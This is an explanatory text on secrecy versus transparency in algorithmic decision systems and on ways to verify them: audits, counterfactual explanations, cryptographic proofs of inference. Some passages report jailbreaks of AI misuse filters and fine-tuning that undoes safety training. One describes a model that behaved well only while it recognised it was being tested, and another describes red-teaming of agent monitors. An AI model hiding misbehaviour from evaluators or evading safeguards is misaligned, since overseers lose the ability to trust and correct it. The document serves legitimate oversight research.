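The French family benefits fund, Cnaf, pays 13.8 million households. It has long scored them for the risk of overpayment, and it refused to release the code it was using, arguing that fraudsters could tailor their claims to the criteria. In January 2026 it introduced a new model and put the code online. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the publication includes all the variables, their weights and how they combine into a score.

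Cnaf's model is logistic, like the credit model that a rival could copy from three answers. Each weight corresponds to an odds ratio, the number by which a fact multiplies the odds of an overpayment, so a weight of 0.69 doubles them. The model has two versions, with 17 and 11 variables, because France is switching to income declarations pre-filled by the state. The variables include income, the benefits a household receives and whether it has a child over 19. Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address. It says the model selects 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks its inspectors carry out on documents or in person.

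Cnaf's position on secrecy was inconsistent. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading a lawsuit against the scoring, reports in a brief titled *Mémoire en observations* that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its current code in court five days after publishing the new model. Cnaf had also not yet answered a request for the previous version, in use since 2018. Preventing gaming hardly justifies withholding a retired model when its replacement is public.

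The dispute about fairness continued after publication. Cnaf's own statisticians had found that single parents and people on low incomes were overrepresented among the 5% of recipients with the highest scores, under both the old model and the new one. Cnaf disputes the study's reliability and argues that a model designed to find overpayments will inevitably select more poor households. The claimants call that indirect discrimination and have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. In January 2026 they expected a hearing that spring.

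Most of the published variables are hard to game, because a household would have to give up income or benefits to change them. The exception is how often people lower the income figures that the state has filled in for them. But anyone who leaves those figures alone to avoid suspicion can no longer cheat by lowering them. The greater danger is that an honest person whose figure is too high will be afraid to correct it and will lose money she is entitled to.

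### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to help decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and later let journalists examine the model. Like the model that exposed the error about asthma and pneumonia, it added up a contribution from each variable, which people could read from a curve. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 15 variables, none of which explicitly referred to gender or ethnic background.

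The city tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and most of the difference disappeared. In 2023 they tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications. Dutch citizens and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also did not clearly outperform the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

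Smart Check was unfair even though Amsterdam was open about it and left out gender and ethnicity. But the city had said in advance what it would measure, so it could not easily ignore a bad result. Rotterdam also had a test for bias and never ran it. A secretive agency could run the same tests as Amsterdam, but no one outside would know if it kept using a system that failed them.

### Tax returns

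Tax authorities have a better case for secrecy, because taxpayers write many of the numbers on their returns themselves. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores returns with formulas derived partly from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. A taxpayer who knew what size of deduction raises the score could claim slightly less. Since 1981, federal law has protected the selection standards from disclosure if the Treasury determines that releasing them would seriously impair tax enforcement.

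Research on a public rule shows that this concern is realistic. Spain's tax agency monitors companies more closely once their reported revenue exceeds €6 million. In 2018 Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez reported that an unusually large number of companies declared revenue just below that threshold. The effect was stronger in industries where transactions leave more of a paper trail, so closer monitoring would reveal more.

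But secrecy only partly explains why people report accurately. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. These people all face the same secret formulas, so the difference comes from whether the IRS can check what they report, although employers also withhold tax from wages.

Researchers have been able to study who gets audited even though the formulas are secret. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used confidential tax records to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low earners. The gap would have been smaller if the IRS had looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax instead of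 the returns most likely to contain an overclaimed credit. The head of the IRS acknowledged the disparity, and the agency said it would audit fewer people who claim the credit.

In the Netherlands, the tax administration used a machine-learning model to help select parents for checks on their childcare benefits. It abandoned the model after a national scandal over false accusations of fraud. Braun and colleagues recount that the data protection authority criticised the model for using Dutch citizenship as a factor. Taxpayers could have learned this, like the American disparity, without finding out how to cheat.

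### Open and closed spam filters

SpamAssassin, a free email filter first released in 2001, works much like the invented five-word filter. It uses hundreds of public rules to add or subtract points, and by default it marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5. Volunteers set the points by running the rules on large collections of mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Anyone can download the program, so spammers can test a message against it before sending it.

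SpamAssassin remained useful because much of what it relies on is not in the public code. Each organisation can train a word filter on its own mail, so a spammer with a copy of the rules still doesn't know what a particular company's mail looks like. SpamAssassin can also check shared lists of addresses that have recently sent spam.

Google says that Gmail's closed filter blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. There is no comparable figure for the open-source SpamAssassin, whose results vary with how each organisation sets it up. Even a fair comparison would be weak evidence of whether secrecy helps, because Google can also recognise new campaigns quickly from the mail of more than a billion users.

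In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested attacks on two spam filters that judged messages only by their words. Attackers who could try messages on a filter got half of the blocked spam through with small changes. Attackers without any feedback could do the same, but needed about five times as many changes. For these filters, secrecy made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

Publishing a requirement can also make senders behave better. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to prove that their mail comes from the stated domain and to keep complaints low. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Even for a sender who studies the rule closely, the straightforward way to satisfy it is to do what Google wants.

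### When ranking rules became public

Search rankings are the clearest example of people gaming a system after its rules were disclosed. In 1998 Google's founders published PageRank, which rates a web page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. Website owners began to buy and trade links, and some built networks of worthless sites that linked to each other. For years, until 2016, Google also displayed a rough PageRank score for every page, which made it easier for link sellers to set prices.

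In 2024, internal documents describing about 14,000 attributes in Google's search systems leaked, and Google confirmed that they were genuine. The documents suggested that Google used clicks more than its representatives had implied, but they did not show how much each attribute counted or whether Google still used it. Nobody seems to have measured whether manipulation of search rankings increased after the leak.

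Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, but withheld the parts that deal with safety and advertising. Within hours, readers found labels that recorded whether a post came from Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used them only for statistics, and removed them. Readers also noticed that groups could reduce an account's reach by coordinating complaints against it. According to an entry in the public register of software flaws, people exploited this in March and April 2023, which would mean that some of them began before they could read the code.

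### Filters against the misuse of AI models

Developers of large AI models use filters to block requests for help with serious crimes, such as making weapons. They publish their rules for users, the kinds of harm they look for and some test results. They generally withhold the exact thresholds, most of the training examples and the signs that lead them to suspend an account. Some filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are open for anyone to download and examine.

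Anthropic has described one of its methods, a new filter, in some detail. In early 2025 it reported that the filter reduced the success rate of a large set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while the model refused only slightly more harmless requests. It then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels in about a week. Keeping the filter's weights and thresholds secret did not stop these four, but most of the others failed.

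Attempts at evasion are therefore well documented here, and a single success could do far more harm than one spam email. That justifies withholding details an attacker could use directly, but not how often a filter blocks legitimate work or how many suspended users win their appeals, since neither figure would help anyone evade detection. Anthropic already publishes figures on suspensions and appeals.

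Software security offers a way to limit how long secrecy lasts. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes later. Google's Project Zero gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they meet the deadline, it normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Since July 2025 it has also publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding technical details that could help attackers exploit it before it is fixed.

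An agency could treat selection rules similarly, publishing a rule's purpose and error rates while it is in use and the rule itself once it has been replaced. A repair closes a software flaw, but a new fraud model may reuse most of the old variables. The agency would then have a reason to wait longer before publishing the old rule, though it should have to say which variables are still sensitive.

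### Evidence and assertion

| System | What its owner withheld | Reason given | What came out | Evidence of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Indicators and model | People would adjust their conduct | An outline and a few examples | None offered |
| Rotterdam | Trained model, training data | Gaming, privacy | Everything, after the model's retirement | None offered |
| Sweden's parental benefit model | Code, variables, number flagged | Gaming | Results by group | None offered |
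| France's benefit model | Code in use, until 2026 | Gaming | The full new model | No measurement yet |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Little | None needed | Model and failed pilot | Not tested |
| US tax scores | Formulas | Gaming | Racial gap in audits | Indirect, from Spain's public threshold |
| Spam filters | Little (SpamAssassin) or most details (Gmail) | Gaming | SpamAssassin's rules | Strong, for both kinds |
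| Search and social media rankings | Most details | Manipulation | PageRank, leaked documents, Twitter's code | Strong for links, unclear for the rest |
| AI misuse filters | Thresholds, most training data | Misuse | Methods and test results | Strong, even without the details |

No public evidence of gaming has emerged from the four welfare systems whose owners claimed that disclosure would cause it. The evidence of gaming is strong for spam, links and AI misuse, where people control most of the system's input and can try repeatedly. Cofone and Strandburg observe that those who cite gaming as a reason for secrecy rarely explain why its harms would outweigh the benefits of disclosure. In the welfare cases, secrecy hid weak predictions, unequal treatment and a doubtful estimate of fraud.

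Successful cheats are hard to count, so a lack of evidence does not prove that gaming never happens. The amount of fraud an agency detects is a poor measure of gaming because it also depends on how hard the agency looks. Cnaf detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, and this rise came before anyone could have read its new code. Random checks would provide better evidence, and Cnaf already carries out some. It could compare the overpayment rates found in these checks before and after January 2026, provided it allows for the change to pre-filled declarations. In minutes published by Cnaf (2025), its ethics committee said that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid.

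## Checking a system without publishing it

Sweden's benefit agency never published its model, but outsiders could measure how it treated women and immigrants once the agency's supervisor released the model's results. Owners of secret systems can also tell people what would have changed the decisions about them, let an inspector bound by confidentiality examine their files, or prove which model produced a result without revealing the model.

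### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed a decision about them, without explaining how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduces the idea with the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. The paper proposes that companies give such an explanation with every automated decision, favourable or not, so that people can understand the decision, contest it or find out what to change.

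To find such an explanation, the bank searches for an invented applicant x′ who gets the desired result y′ and is otherwise as close as possible to the real applicant x. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model. The first term penalises an x′ that misses the desired result, and the bank raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second term is the distance between the two applicants:

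d(x, x′) = sum over every variable k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person in the data lies from the median on variable k. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale.

Suppose the bank's score is an applicant's income in thousands of pounds plus 5 points for every year since her last missed payment, and the bank lends at 60. The woman earns £30,000 and missed a payment three years ago, so she scores 45. If the typical deviations are £12,000 and two years, these changes would all get her the loan:

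| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 | 45 + 15 = 60 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Six years since the missed payment | 30 + 30 = 60 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Income of £40,000 and four years | 40 + 20 = 60 | 10/12 + 1/2 = 1.33 |

The higher income is the closest change by this measure, but it may be the hardest to achieve. She can get the three extra years by waiting. The formula measures the size of a change relative to the differences between people in the data, not how hard the change would be for her. It also treats the variables as independent, although a better-paid job might require a move that the bank counts against her. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

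Some counterfactuals are impossible to act on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict US law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then calculated what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. For both Black students among the five they report, the changes included being white. Neither student could act on that, but it would be good evidence for a complaint because it shows that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. The results also depend on how the distance between the original and changed inputs is measured. When the researchers used raw units, one student with a grade average of 2.7 needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

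Counterfactuals also reveal part of the rule. The first two rows of the table both describe someone exactly at the pass mark, so £15,000 of income must count for as much as three years. Anyone who has both answers knows the whole rule for these two variables. A single answer reveals much less, and de Laat thinks a report on one decision gives a person only limited clues for gaming the system. The bank could reveal less by rounding its answers up.

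The woman could test the bank's answer by earning £45,000 and applying again, but by then the bank may have a different model. An inspector with access to the model could check the answer in seconds.

### Full disclosure to an overseer

De Laat argues that oversight bodies should have full access to information about a system, even when publishing it would be harmful. Published training data could expose people's private lives, and a published model could be gamed by applicants or copied by rivals. These harms depend on who gets the information, and a body that must keep it secret causes none of them. They are therefore reasons to withhold it from the public but not from an oversight body.

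He would begin with systems that serve public purposes and pressure private companies later. The overseer would also help ensure that individuals get their explanations. If developers learn to build models that are understandable and hard to game, he would like the public to see more.

The argument depends on overseers acting on what they see. In 2018, the Swedish agency's supervisor found that the agency's model treated people unequally, but the agency kept using it until 2025. Overseers therefore need the power to stop a system, or at least to publish their findings.

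### What auditors can find with more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | Submit invented applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or some activations | See how close each refusal was |
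| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate which small changes would do most to reverse a decision |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Look for mislabelled borrowers in the records |

White-box access makes searching for failures much faster. A small colour photo like those in the experiments with altered images consists of 3,072 numbers. An auditor with the weights can calculate, in a single pass back through the network, how a slight change to each number would affect the output. Without the weights, she would need about 3,000 queries to estimate the same thing, and would have to repeat them after every step of the search. White-box searches also find different failures, such as strings of gibberish that bypass a language model's safeguards.

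Retraining a model reveals abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed, which an auditor who can only send prompts might never see. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If she can only query the model, she can collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. With white-box access, she can also train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't adapt its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than the conversations, but it isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

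*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and shows what the system does. The paper does not settle when auditors need more. For a credit model with a few dozen variables, queries and past records may answer most of their questions. These methods are less adequate for a language model that can recognise when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's safety tests until researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

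Companies can let auditors examine a model's internals without letting the weights leave company servers. Auditors can run their analyses through a remote interface, or develop them on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. The interface needs careful design, because some internal readings would let auditors reconstruct the weights. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

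### Access under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities that supervise high-risk systems can demand full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Starting with the data and documents makes sense for learned models, whose code reveals little about their decisions. For large general-purpose models, the European Commission can run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Act requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets.

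The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, including those that recommend content. The companies must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. A company can ask to change a researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets, but must propose another way to provide suitable data. It may also remove confidential passages from the published audit report, though regulators receive the full version.

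### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies voluntarily give outside evaluators access to their systems. A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (METR, 2026). The test required Anthropic's cooperation because the monitors watch work inside the company, and Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information. He found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account in March 2026. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

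METR also investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026. It had planned to spend two days at the company, but the data it first received had limitations, and OpenAI invited it back twice to examine more. These extra visits improved the investigation, but an evaluator that works by invitation can't insist on them. It may also hesitate to publish a harsh report if it wants to be invited again. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it.

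Confidentiality also limits what readers can learn from an evaluation. If an evaluator finds that a monitor works but can't describe the attacks used to test it, readers rely less on the company but have to trust the evaluator's judgment. Whether that is an improvement depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, and on what happens if it misses something. Casper and colleagues point to US financial auditing, where the law restricts conflicts of interest. They also recommend that every audit state what access the auditors had, because a clean result means less if the auditors could only send queries.

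### Committing to a model

Even an inspector who has read every weight in a bank's model cannot tell whether the bank used that model for a particular applicant. Publishing the model would not solve this problem, since the bank could still run a different one. In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations commit to their rules in advance and then prove that each decision followed them. This would be especially useful for decisions that involve chance, such as random tax audits. Someone who can rerun the draw in private can repeat it until a friend is not selected, and the program's code would not show that this had happened.

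Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a cryptographic commitment to a sealed envelope. The bank publishes a short string calculated from the model's weights and secret random numbers. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later claim that the string was calculated from other weights.

For a simple model, an applicant can check her score against the commitment with a little arithmetic. Suppose a bank adds 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 2 for each recent move, and wants to keep both weights secret. For each weight w, it chooses a random number r and publishes

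C = the remainder when 2ʷ × 3ʳ is divided by 23

With r = 5 for the first weight, 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. With r = 4 for the second, 2² × 3⁴ = 324, which leaves a remainder of 2. The bank publishes 12 and 2. Nobody can work out the first weight from the 12 alone, because any weight from 0 to 10 would produce it with some choice of r.

An applicant with two missed payments and one recent move scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The bank tells her this score and combines its random numbers in the same way, 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14. She then makes two calculations:

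- From the published numbers: 12² × 2 = 288, which leaves 12.
- From what the bank told her: 2⁸ × 3¹⁴ = 1,224,440,064, which also leaves 12.

They match, so the score fits the committed weights. With numbers this small, the bank could use trial and error to find a false score that also passes. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do that.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. Here the applicant learns her score, from which she can work out only that twice the first weight plus the second is 8. The result itself can still leak information. If another applicant, with one missed payment and one move, learned that her score was 5, the two women could together work out both weights.

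### Proving what a neural network did

A neural network needs a more elaborate proof because it does more than multiply and add. The company follows these steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. When a request arrives, it runs the model and records every intermediate number.
3. It commits to those numbers as well. Each step of the calculation gives an equation that they must satisfy.
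4. It multiplies the error in each equation by a random number, adds up the results and proves that the total is zero.
5. It sends the proof with the answer, and anyone can check it against the published commitment.

The fourth step makes it unnecessary to check the equations one by one. If they all hold, every error is zero and so is the total. If any equation fails, the total can still be zero by chance, with probability 1/p when the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number p, as in the example with 23. The random numbers are calculated from the commitments, so a cheat can't learn them before fixing the intermediate numbers. A zero-knowledge proof also adds random values that mask the weights and activations.

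Such proofs have become much faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a time for a tiny language model, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures a system called DeepProve, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures an older one called zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The times come from different machines and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

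| System | Weights in the model | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 | One run | 14 seconds, on a laptop |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 64 tokens | 270 seconds |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 1,024 tokens | 1,278 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

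Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to do it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token of a reply, and it can't detect that a company has cut a reply short.

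Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for or from a cheaper one that a middleman substituted. Both systems address this, but only for a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary from one run to the next. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company that wants to prove its replies this way has to serve the whole-number version, which scored up to 1.7 points lower on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

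Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, leaves the served model unchanged and checks a random sample of its calculations. If a company falsifies a share σ of the work, the chance that k checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

Song's target for the chance that falsified work passes every check is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵, low enough to defeat a cheat who can try an enormous number of times. Reaching it takes 105 checks of each kind if the company falsifies half the work and 691 if it falsifies a tenth. By default, Song guarantees detection only when at least half the work is falsified, so a company could falsify slightly less than half on every reply and fall outside the guarantee. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

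Most systems that decide about loans or benefits are far smaller than a language model. If a laptop can prove a run of a model with 250,000 weights in 14 seconds, computing time should not stop a credit agency from proving that it used the model it committed to. Someone would still have to write the software and require the agency to use it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to governments, which could prove that they followed a rule even when it has to stay secret.

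### Secure hardware

A specialised chip can provide similar assurance with much less computation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When a company loads a model, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and weights, runs them in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and signs the fingerprint. A customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The model runs almost as fast as usual and doesn't have to switch to whole-number arithmetic.

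The customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Song lists the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to leaks as possible points of failure, and notes that the method ties a company to particular chips. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of recent Intel and AMD processors and extract signing keys. Their attack required physical access to the machine, but that requirement offers little protection here because the company under scrutiny usually owns the machine or rents it from a business partner.

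Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can show that a system applied its rule, but not that the decision was right, so someone still has to examine the rule. If the spam filter gave "Lagos" a weight of +1.8, its owner could commit to that weight and prove that every email from Lagos got the score the filter prescribes. A bank could likewise prove that it applied its model correctly, even if the model discriminates or the applicant's file contains someone else's debts.

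### Judging a system by its results

Outsiders can examine some effects of a rule without seeing it if they have the decisions, the outcomes and the group each person belongs to. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are generally the best way to uncover systematic bias, better than explanations of single decisions.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores and later arrest records for thousands of defendants in Florida. Among those whom police did not arrest again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings can be true, as an invented example with two groups of loan applicants shows:

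| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would fail to repay | 200 | 100 |
| Refused, and would have failed to repay | 100 | 50 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 100 | 50 |
| Share of refusals that were right | 50% | 50% |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 12.5% | 5.6% |

A refusal is equally likely to be right in either group, yet a reliable borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in the other group. Such a gap is unavoidable if the groups repay at different rates, the bank's predictions are imperfect, and it catches the same share of bad risks in each group with equally reliable refusals. Error rates show whether a gap exists and how large it is, but not which kind of equality the law should require or whether the gap comes from biased records, a proxy for race or a real difference in risk.

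A real bank also couldn't fill in the fourth row of the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Sweden's random checks on parents served the same purpose.

Small groups are harder to test. With only 100 reliable borrowers in each group, the difference between 12.5% and 5.6% could easily be due to chance. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a system fails with probability p, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a system that passes 10,000 tests could still plausibly fail three times in 10,000, or 300 times in a million decisions. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. A fault that appears only with one unusual combination of facts may never come up in the tests, and a developer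 who knows the tests can correct the system's results on them without fixing what caused the errors.

Audit results can also become outdated, because a bank may retrain its model or a recession may change which borrowers fail to repay. With a commitment and proofs, the bank can show that it still uses the model the auditors tested, but the auditors would need new results to find out how well that model works in a recession.
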